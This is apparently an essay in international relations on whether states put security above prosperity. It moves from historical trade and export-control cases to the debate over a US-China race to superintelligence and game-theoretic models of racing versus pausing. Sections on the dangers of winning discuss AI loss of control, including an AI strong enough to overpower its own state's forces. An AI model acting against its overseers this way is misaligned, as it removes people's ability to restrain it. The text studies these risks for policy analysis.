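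The setting should have suited Keohane's theory. The two sides were allies, they traded constantly and expected to continue, and they had an institution to watch for cheating. If cheating was the main obstacle to cooperation, the codes should all have worked fairly well. Some did, such as the one on how customs officers value imports, but others disappointed, including those on technical standards and government purchasing. Grieco argued that the Europeans resisted fully applying or extending these codes because they expected American firms to gain more from them.

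The variation is hard to explain for anyone who thinks only cheating matters. But it is weak evidence that states put security first, because no European government feared an American attack. It also fails the test of the two deals. European governments bought telephone exchanges and power equipment from national firms, and if those markets had opened, the firms could have lost business that they would never have made up in America. The governments may have protected them to avoid absolute losses, or for political reasons. Milner, who reviewed Grieco's book among others in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, observed that this research concentrated on the system of states. Analysis at that level misses a ministry's preference for a particular supplier.

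### American responses to Japanese industry

By the late 1980s many Americans thought Japan was overtaking them in advanced technology, while the Soviet threat was fading. In *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991), Michael Mastanduno looked at how the US government responded in three industries.

The FS-X fighter aircraft is the case that best fits Grieco's theory. *Troubled partnership* (Lorell, 1995), written for the US Air Force, gives its history. Japan had wanted to build its own fighter, but American officials persuaded it to develop one jointly from the American F-16, and the two governments signed an agreement in 1988. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department then objected that Japan would use what it learned to build a civilian aircraft industry. In 1989 the new Bush administration reopened the agreement, secured about 40% of the production work for American companies, and restricted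 Japan's access to some of the aircraft's software.

The administration threatened trade sanctions over satellites because the Japanese government was reserving its orders for domestic firms that were still learning the business. Japan agreed in 1990 to open its purchases of commercial satellites to foreign bidders. The agreement slowed a future competitor, but it also won orders for American companies, so a government that cared only about absolute gains could have sought the same agreement.

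By contrast, the White House declined to back a large programme for high-definition television, as it did not want government to pick industries to support. Some officials had argued that whoever made the new sets would also dominate the market for the chips and displays inside them, on which the military would come to depend. The Economic Policy Institute (1989), a Washington think tank, described how the Defense Department and its research agency were trying to stop the loss of American chip and television manufacturing, and called the initiative unprecedented in US history. In 1990 the head of the research agency, who had championed the idea, lost his post.

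Mastanduno concluded that relative gains did matter to American officials, but how much they influenced policy depended on which agencies were in charge and what those agencies believed about markets. The television case is the most informative of the three because officials who preferred free markets prevailed even after the security argument had been heard in full.

None of this involved a serious fear of war, since American troops were defending Japan throughout. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, complained that earlier studies of relative gains had not separated policies that governments adopted for security from those they adopted for prosperity. A government that expects to lose its aircraft industry to a competitor has a good economic reason to object. The FS-X restrictions show concern about Japan's gains, but they are weak evidence on whether states put security above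 prosperity.

### Trade between future enemies

Liberman's own cases avoid this problem, because the countries in them did go to war. He studied British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and found that relative gains were not very important in either.

In 1898 Germany began building a battle fleet to rival Britain's. Britain responded by building more battleships and settling its disputes with France and Russia, but it kept trading with Germany until August 1914. The politician Joseph Chamberlain campaigned for tariffs from 1903, partly on the grounds that Britain was falling behind, and in 1906 voters gave his free-trade opponents a landslide majority.

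Liberman gives several reasons why a government might behave this way. In a multipolar world, one with many great powers, a state can find new allies, and cutting trade with one rival does little for its safety. The countries that threaten each other most are also likely to gain about equally from trade. And economic conflict can make an opponent more dangerous.

The last of these reasons applies strongly to Japan. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil and kept doing so after Japan invaded China in 1937. It restricted aviation fuel and scrap metal in 1940 but delayed a full oil embargo, partly because President Roosevelt feared that one would push Japan into seizing the Dutch East Indies. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the administration froze Japan's assets, and the freeze became an oil embargo. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months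 later.

So the United States did end trade with Japan before the war, but it was responding to the Japanese army's actions, not to the growth of Japan's economy. American officials first restricted goods that the army could use at once. A realist can fairly say that they acted too late. That would make the case another example, like American engagement with China, of a government not following good advice.

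*Trade in War*, a study of commerce between countries at war with each other, finds a similar pattern. It sorts products by how quickly the enemy can turn its gains from trade into military capability and by how much revenue the state would lose from a ban. States have reason to ban a product only when the enemy can benefit quickly and the lost revenue is small. If the enemy would need years to benefit, the state expects the war to end first. If the revenue is large, the state needs it for its long-term security. On this account, trading with an enemy can be a way of putting security first, though governments can misjudge how long the war will last.

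### CoCom

The closest precedent for today's chip restrictions is the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. Mastanduno wrote its history in an essay for Daedalus' *Searching for Security in a Global Economy* (1991). By 1947 the Truman administration was ready to wage economic warfare. Its aim, according to a National Security Council record, was "the greatest economic injury to the USSR and its satellites". In 1949 Congress gave the president power to restrict any export in peacetime, and the United States brought its allies into CoCom, a joint body whose members agreed by consensus on lists of goods to withhold. CoCom eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

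From the start, most CoCom members wanted to ban only exports with direct military uses, while the United States wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy. The allies accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War but pressed for looser controls once it ended, and CoCom cut its lists in 1954, 1957 and 1958. The United States kept its own controls near their wartime level, and West European and Japanese firms moved into the markets that American firms could not enter.

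The allies' behaviour is hard to reconcile with strict priority for security. The West Europeans were the ones who wanted to trade, although Soviet armies were far closer to Bonn than to Washington. They had more to gain, because Eastern Europe was a nearby market for their machinery. American companies had few customers there and made little effort to find more before the mid-1960s. In defence of the realist view, American protection gave the Europeans less reason to worry, and some may have thought that machine tools made little difference to Soviet power. But the embargo was broadest when war seemed most likely and shrank when the danger receded, as we would expect under weighted priority.

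American policy seems at first to fit the realist view much better. By the early 1960s the stricter American list was costing American firms business while doing little to weaken the Soviet bloc, which could buy the goods elsewhere. This is an example of Lieshout's problem of the wrong baseline. Congress nonetheless made controls harder to relax in 1962. In a 1969 law, Congress blamed excessive restrictions for damaging the balance of payments and called for a shorter list, but President Nixon waited to shorten it until 1973, after the Soviets had made political concessions. His adviser Henry Kissinger thought expanding trade without getting something in return was a gift.

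Mastanduno traces this persistence largely to laws and habits from the early Cold War, more than to the balance of power. Officials decided on licences in secret, exporters could not appeal to a court, and any one of several agencies could hold up a change. When the Carter administration asked the agencies for a short list of critical technologies, each nominated its own candidates, and the result covered much of modern industry. By the end of the 1970s the government was also restricting exports to countries that posed no military threat to the United States, over human rights and terrorism.

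Export controls also had a modest economic cost. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that they had cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985, or roughly 0.2% of national output. When stricter controls were likely to cost more, governments weighed the costs against the benefits. In 1976, a panel led by the Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy recommended in a report for the Defense Department that the most critical know-how be withheld even from friendly countries. The Carter administration rejected the idea because it expected the economic and diplomatic costs to exceed the security benefits.

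The Reagan administration was less cautious. West European governments had agreed to help build a pipeline that would bring them Siberian gas, and in 1982 Washington tried to stop the project by forbidding the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply it, even under contracts they had already signed. The European governments called the ban contrary to international law and told their firms to carry on. American companies lobbied against the sanctions too, and Reagan lifted them that November. The Europeans also complained that Reagan was asking them to accept losses he would not impose at home, since in 1981 he had ended an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union that was unpopular with American farmers. Grain is less useful to an army than energy technology, but both trades eased the strain on the Soviet economy, which the administration wanted to weaken.

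### When security won

| Case | Danger of war | Cost of restricting trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany before 1914 | Growing | High | Trade continued |
| United States and Japan, 1937–1941 | Growing, then acute | Low | Trade continued, then stopped |
| United States and Japan in the 1980s | None | Varied | Limits on the FS-X, no large television programme |
| CoCom during the Korean War | Acute | Low for the United States, higher for its allies | Broad embargo |
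| CoCom after 1954 | Lower | Rising, mostly for the allies | Narrower joint embargo, strict American one |

Governments most clearly put security ahead of trade when they thought war was close and the goods had an obvious military use. They were also more likely to do so if other suppliers would join in. Raymond Vernon and Ethan Kapstein, writing in the same issue of Daedalus, point out that agreement on joint controls was relatively easy because a few countries, most of them in NATO, did nearly all the advanced research. Trade continued when the danger was distant, when the customer could buy elsewhere, or when an embargo seemed likely to start the war it was meant to prepare for.

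Powell's model explains the timing of these decisions well but fits the later Cold War less well. By the 1970s each superpower could destroy the other, so a somewhat richer Soviet Union should not have made an attack more likely, but the Reagan administration still tightened controls. Snidal's emphasis on the number of states fits this period better, since there were only two superpowers. The controls cost the United States little, which may explain as much as either model.

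No government in these cases knowingly gave up a large part of its national income in peacetime to hold a rival back. The cases therefore support weighted priority, but they don't really test whether any government would go further. Like the Cold War superpowers, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but they trade with each other far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. A broad embargo would therefore cost both of them far more than CoCom cost any country.

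## The argument that survival drives a race to advanced AI

In the earlier rivalries, no government thought that a shipment of machine tools or grain could settle the contest for good. Some writers on AI think that a lead in AI could. They expect the great powers to race because the state that comes second might never again be able to defend itself. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

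1. Advanced AI could give one state a decisive advantage.
2. A lead in AI could become permanent.
3. Rival governments know this.
4. No authority can make them keep a promise to hold back.
5. So each state races, and accepts the economic cost.

The conclusion also holds only if governments give survival some priority over prosperity, but weighted priority is enough when the danger is this great. A race over AI would therefore be consistent with either strict or weighted priority.

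### The race as a game

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to race or hold back. If they make the same choice, they stay equally powerful, and each has security worth 50. If only one races, it gains a decisive advantage worth 100 and the other gets nothing. Any state that races also loses 10 in prosperity. These figures are invented, and the first number in each cell is A's result.

| | B holds back | B races |
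|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | 0, 90 |
| A races | 90, 0 | 40, 40 |

If B holds back, A gets 90 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and nothing by holding back. So A should race whatever it expects B to do, and B is in the same position. Both end up with 40, although each would get 50 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing is the best reply here because a lead changes a state's security by 50, which is more than the 10 it gives up by racing. Suppose officials think a lead has only a 10% chance of being decisive and otherwise makes no difference. On average, being ahead then adds 5 and being behind takes away 5, so neither state should race. At 30%, the change is 15 and both should race. Brooks thought neorealists assume that governments consider only the worst case. Such a government will race however small the chance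 is.

In the table, dominance is also worth twice as much as parity, which fits offensive realism. A government that only wanted to be secure might value both at 50. It would then get 40 by racing against a rival that held back and 50 by holding back too, so it would race only if it feared its rival would race. The table also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its own AI, or that the other state sabotages the project first.

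The assumption that a state gives up 10 by racing is also debatable. If AI is profitable, companies will build it anyway, and a government can race without giving anything up.

### Could AI give a decisive advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the first premise in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He draws an analogy to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

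Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome those as well. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes more carefully between two kinds of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps by using a cyberweapon against their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would defeat the deterrents too and leave rivals at its mercy. Like Waltz, they think states protect their relative power for the sake of safety, but they expect AI to change what that power depends on. If AI agents can do skilled work, a country with more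 chips has, in effect, a larger workforce.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI would undo nuclear deterrence. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, and Fearon also includes superintelligence in the term. He argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. To protect its cities from a nuclear-armed enemy, a state would have to destroy the enemy's entire nuclear force in a first strike or stop practically every weapon from arriving.

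A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time, using a system the attacker could never fully test. If there were 200 targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each target to 99.9% would bring overall success to 82%, which still leaves an 18% risk of nuclear retaliation. The defender can also add decoys.

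Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course at random, and a state that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to invent weapons that nobody can yet imagine, and *Superintelligence Strategy* also allows for "unknown unknowns". Fearon objects that we can no longer discuss policy usefully if we may assume AI has any power that physics allows. He adds that racing would not make much sense in that case either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

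His case is convincing against the weapons described so far, but it depends on defenders having time to respond. Some of the alternatives he suggests would take years to build, and a rival that advanced very quickly might strike before they were finished. However, the rival would also have to build and deploy its new sensors and drones in that time. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it.

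Fearon accepts that AI could matter a lot in more limited conflicts. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. In the game, such an advantage might raise the leader's security to 65 and lower the other state's to 35. Both states would still race if it cost them 10, but not if it cost them 20. So if he is right, governments have some reason to race but much less reason to accept large economic losses.

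Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a version of the argument that mentions drones rather than a disarming nuclear strike. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party might fail to control their AI, and that even if they succeeded, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger more than shown it. A country could lead in cyberattacks, robotics or scientific discovery without leading in the others. It would also need minerals, factories, energy and trained military units to turn a better model into a drone fleet.

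Cyberattacks need far less of this. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives the example of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. The paper argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. It predicts that states will be able to field such capabilities within weeks. But defenders can use them too. With access to Mythos, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. The Mythos example is good evidence that a lead in AI can quickly bring a military advantage, but not that the advantage would be decisive.

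### Could a lead become permanent?

Governments can often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. If one cheats this year, the other can retaliate next year. A permanent lead in advanced AI would remove this restraint, because the state that fell behind could never retaliate.

Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on the danger of falling behind in AI. Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more of them, but that an AI lead might be "never recoverable" because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

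A short delay could matter more as progress speeds up. If AI capability, on some scale, doubles every year, a state that is six months ahead has about 1.4 times its rival's capability. If better AI cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead gives it eight times its rival's capability. The follower is still only six months behind, so the advantage will shrink once progress slows. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop its rival from catching up.

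Anthropic's paper describes a more gradual way for a lead to grow. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its improved models then do more of the research. The paper says the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to tighten chip controls and prevent "distillation", in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones.

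So far, though, American companies have only a small lead over China's. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead, and attributes the small gap largely to distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that China could easily steal the most important algorithms. The risk of copying and theft gives the United States a reason to improve security, but it also makes a permanent lead less plausible, since a rival that can copy each advance will not stay far behind. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* similarly argues that one side could pull far ahead only if it made a breakthrough it could defend.

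Aschenbrenner's forecasts about China have had mixed results. He thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, but expected China to become competitive, and it has. He also saw at least a reasonable chance that China would make advanced chips on a large scale within a few years, which hasn't happened yet. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

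Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, disputes the idea of a single race in his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He wrote that American companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, but that the two countries' best models were already almost equally good at many everyday tasks, such as translation and routine coding. China could also do better than the United States at spreading cheap models abroad and putting AI into robots and factories. Kahl therefore expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in different areas and neither wins outright. He and Jim Mitre had earlier counted five separate races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy.

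Anthropic accepts part of this view in its paper. It rejects the idea of a finish line and says that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But it still considers model quality the most important part of the competition, because it expects the best models to drive both geopolitical change and adoption. Aschenbrenner would go further, since he expects superintelligence to automate research, factories and armies. If he is right, a state that led in superintelligence would soon lead in most of Kahl's other areas.

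Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls himself a sceptic "only of the decisive strategic advantage", not of AI. He thinks the United States needs more electricity, more manufacturing and wider use of AI, or China may do better once compute is no longer the main constraint.

Much of this disagreement depends on how AI develops. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably with more compute and data. If they are right, he says, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years and transform world politics. But he cautions that it is "not a given" and that unexpected bottlenecks could slow progress. He also thinks that if AI can rapidly improve itself, middle powers might never catch up with the two leaders, the United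 States and China. This does not imply that China would be unable to catch the United States.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that the website Kritik Bakis republished, argues that if progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive, which would justify enormous investment in the best models. If AI instead stays uneven and eventually reaches limits, the essay argues, governments should put more effort into diffusion, the spread of the technology through the economy.

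Rapid recent progress makes the possibility of superintelligence hard to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence that the first country to build it will stay ahead. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, forecast in the RAND collection that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on computers. Models like Mythos are a clear step in that direction.

### What governments believe

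The game depends on what governments think a lead is worth, whether or not they are right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders could act on fear of an AI-enabled first strike even if such a strike were technically impossible. In that case, Fearon's objection would show that the race was a mistake, but states would race anyway.

American officials have often spoken as if they accept the argument. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI action plan *Winning the Race*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned about a Chinese lead, and Amodei cites him in support. Ferguson (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that President Trump postponed an order on voluntary safety reviews in May 2026. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's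 going to get in the way".

Such remarks show that officials value a lead, but not that they expect it to be decisive or permanent. A president who saw AI mainly as a growing industry could have said the same about a rule companies disliked.

There is less evidence that the Chinese government accepts the argument. In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI, so he was treating the third premise as a prediction about China. Anthropic describes the Chinese government as highly motivated to lead and cites tens of billions of dollars in support for AI and chips. But its paper notes that Chinese policy also gives high priority to using AI throughout the economy and in physical machines. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within a few years would probably put more of its effort into building the best model first.

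A race may begin even if only one government believes that a lead in AI would give it a decisive advantage. Suppose American officials think a lead is worth 50 and Chinese officials think it is worth 5. The United States will race and China will at first hold back. Chinese officials may then infer from American behaviour that a lead is worth more than they thought, or fear what the United States will do with its lead, and start racing too.

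American beliefs could also be wrong. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who fear China will win if American companies slow down have misjudged China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. If the two countries race because of a mistaken estimate, their leaders' beliefs explain more of their behaviour than the distribution of power does, which is a problem for structural realism.

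### Why a promise might not be enough

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He contrasts such a treaty with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could have gained a decisive advantage by secretly building a few more. An agreement to hold back on AI, he argues, would be more like an agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all, because if a few months' lead were decisive, one secret project could overpower everyone who had kept their word.

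This argument depends on the first two premises. If a lead of a few months brings only a modest and temporary advantage, a government that discovers cheating can restart its own programme and catch up. In that case, an agreement can work without a world authority to enforce it, as long as governments are likely to detect violations in time.

Detection would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often the same technology. To tell them apart, inspectors would need so much access that they might learn a country's military and commercial secrets. Brundage is more hopeful about the largest systems. Because these run on advanced chips from a few suppliers, and each chip can do only a limited number of calculations, governments could try to account for how companies use most of the world's advanced compute. He admits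 that governments could not check every smaller system, and that past arms control agreements with serious verification took years to prepare.

So anarchy alone does not rule out restraint. It becomes a serious obstacle when cheating could bring a decisive advantage before the other side could detect the cheating and respond. Nobody yet knows whether AI meets that condition.

### How to race, and who pays

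Even those who want the United States to stay ahead disagree about how fast it should go. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to guard their research much more closely and build their largest computing centres at home. He wants the United States to have a lead of perhaps two years, so that it could give up part of that lead to make its systems safer. He thinks a lead of only two months would leave no room to slow down. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he argues, it could offer China a deal that included non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits.

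Amodei also sees a lead as time that can be used for safety. In his September essay he argued that companies in democracies could slow down, but by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. If they were eight months ahead, they could take up to eight months longer. Denying chips to China is one way to lengthen that lead. In an earlier essay, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" during the critical period. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would benefit commercially from limits on them, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

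In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a programme to build AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. The recommendation shows that the race argument had reached an official body, but it did not commit the government to any spending.

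The comparison with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also indicates the cost. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, that project took 0.4% of American output, or about $120 billion in today's economy. Segal reports that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, the year of the Commission's recommendation. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Private investors were therefore already paying for AI on nearly the scale of the Manhattan Project because they hoped to profit from it.

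The speed of AI development is poor evidence that survival comes before prosperity, since the United States can build AI for both reasons. The two goals conflict more clearly when the government stops companies from selling chips or moves resources from profitable uses to the military.

Mearsheimer applied his theory to such a conflict in November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during a controversy over alleged Chinese espionage. In *John Mearsheimer on Chips, China, and the Hawks*, Mearsheimer (2026) argued that Huang was caught up in a larger struggle over China policy and was not the victim of an espionage operation. Huang wanted to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies and maintained that it did not matter who won the AI race. The China hawks, inside and outside the administration, were determined that the United States would win it. Mearsheimer concluded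 that Huang "lost his battle with the hawks and resigned".

Nvidia's board soon reinstated Huang, which undercuts the reading of his resignation as a victory for the balance of power over commerce. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that he was away for 11 days and that the board cited advice from senior levels of the US government. Trump said he had felt "very strongly" that Huang should return. The hawks may still have made progress on policy, since the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology during the same period. But they had not won the argument over chip sales when Huang resigned, because Nvidia still had American approval to sell the H200 to China.

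## The argument that survival counsels against racing

Racing was the best choice in the race game because the only danger to a state was that its rival would get ahead. Some writers agree that governments put survival first, but think that a race to superintelligence would threaten even the winner's survival in other ways. On this view, a government that cared most about survival would try to prevent the race.

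Katzke and Futerman call the problem the Manhattan Trap, after the Manhattan Project. They take two assumptions from people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own security. They treat governments as defensive realists because advocates of racing usually say they want to protect the United States, not to dominate the world. Then they ask what else would follow if both were true.

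### The dangers of winning

War is the earliest danger. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop it. Katzke and Futerman think China might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against American data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would not respond with an all-out nuclear strike.

The United States could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. It might keep the project secret, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. Or Chinese leaders might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a very close race, with no time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem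 either, because the American lead disappears if Chinese spies can steal the research, and an attack becomes more tempting if they can't.

The next danger is loss of control, where people can no longer restrain an AI that acts against their wishes. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene. At that speed, researchers would have little time to check whether methods that controlled one model still worked on a much stronger one. And an AI that could defeat China's armed forces could probably defeat America's too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the conditions that would make winning valuable would also make loss of control more likely and more harmful, though they don't estimate how likely it is.

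Finally, whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army that the United States had over China. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to race in order to defend democracy. But it isn't really about survival as realists understand it, because by Mearsheimer's definition a country can survive a coup with its territory and independence intact. A president who expected to control the AI might not see a danger.

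Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a country could end a race ahead of China and still be no better off than if nobody had raced. If neither side gained a decisive advantage, both might end up with more dangerous weapons and a standoff like the Cold War.

### Would a race lead to war?

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung discuss three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*: being overtaken, starting a war and losing control. They point out that at most one state can win, and it might not be the United States.

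They also describe how war could begin without a deliberate attack on an AI project. A race would encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot measure AI capabilities nearly as well as they can count missiles, so each side might enter a confrontation believing it was stronger. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

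They are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman about preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Nobody has yet seen superintelligence, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over an activity that looked harmless. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

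These are good reasons to think a preventive war is unlikely for now. But leaders who won't start a war over superintelligence because they think it's science fiction also won't give up much to avoid it.

The security dilemma could start a race that neither government wanted. Suppose the United States speeds up its AI projects because it fears a Chinese lead. Chinese officials cannot know whether the United States will use a lead for protection or domination, so they speed up too, which seems to confirm the original American fear. Rendall and his co-authors do not think it is obvious that China is racing to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" have constructed and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese bid for it, and they note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They also doubt that the American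 government is racing consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips.

Some proponents of this argument suggest that governments share methods for keeping AI under control, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Relative gains matter much less here, because an accident in a rival's programme could harm everyone. Helping a rival in this way could make a government safer, although some safety research might also make the rival's AI more useful.

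### How a shared catastrophe changes the best reply

In the race game, each state got 50 if both held back and 40 if both raced. If only one raced, it got 90 and the other got nothing. Now suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 500, so each has an expected loss of 50. The figures are again invented, and A's result comes first.

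| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 50, 50 | −50, 40 |
| A races | 40, −50 | −10, −10 |

If B holds back, A should now hold back too, because 50 is better than 40. But if B races, A should still race, because −10 is better than −50. If A stopped alone, it would face the same risk of catastrophe and also fall behind.

Katzke and Futerman call the choice of whether to race a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a state should race only if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, since neither state wants to be the only one to start racing or the only one to stop.

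In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above 50%. So governments can accept less reliable inspections when they have more to gain from avoiding a race. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), makes the same point against critics who think that verification has to be perfect.

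However, Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a government that puts survival first and races anyway. In the example, American officials think they have a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if they build it. They think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control. Building it therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20% risk, so they build it. If inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, they would hold back. Their priorities would be the same, but their estimate of China's behaviour would have changed.

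### When a moratorium serves self-interest

Roussel and colleagues built a fuller model in which two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes every precaution and moves more slowly. It can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe.

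A safe victory is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the other state gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. When W is 1, the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both states C, whoever caused it. A state's expected payoff is:

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here p is the state's chance of winning, s is the chance that its own AI would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Both s and r are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

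The chance of winning depends on each state's capabilities, its choice and what the paper calls technological uncertainty, described as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one of the two states always wins in the paper's formulas, so this term measures how much luck affects the contest.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with the uncertainty measure at 0.1, each state has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to about 82%. When C is 5, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each state, while racing alone is worth only about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or 0.08.

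| Cost of catastrophe, C | Rival pauses: payoff from pausing | Rival pauses: payoff from racing | Rival races: payoff from pausing | Rival races: payoff from racing | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race in both cases |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause in both cases |

Both states race when C is below about 1.6, and both pause, even without an agreement, when it is above about 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. This middle range is wide because a state that pauses alone while the other races only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

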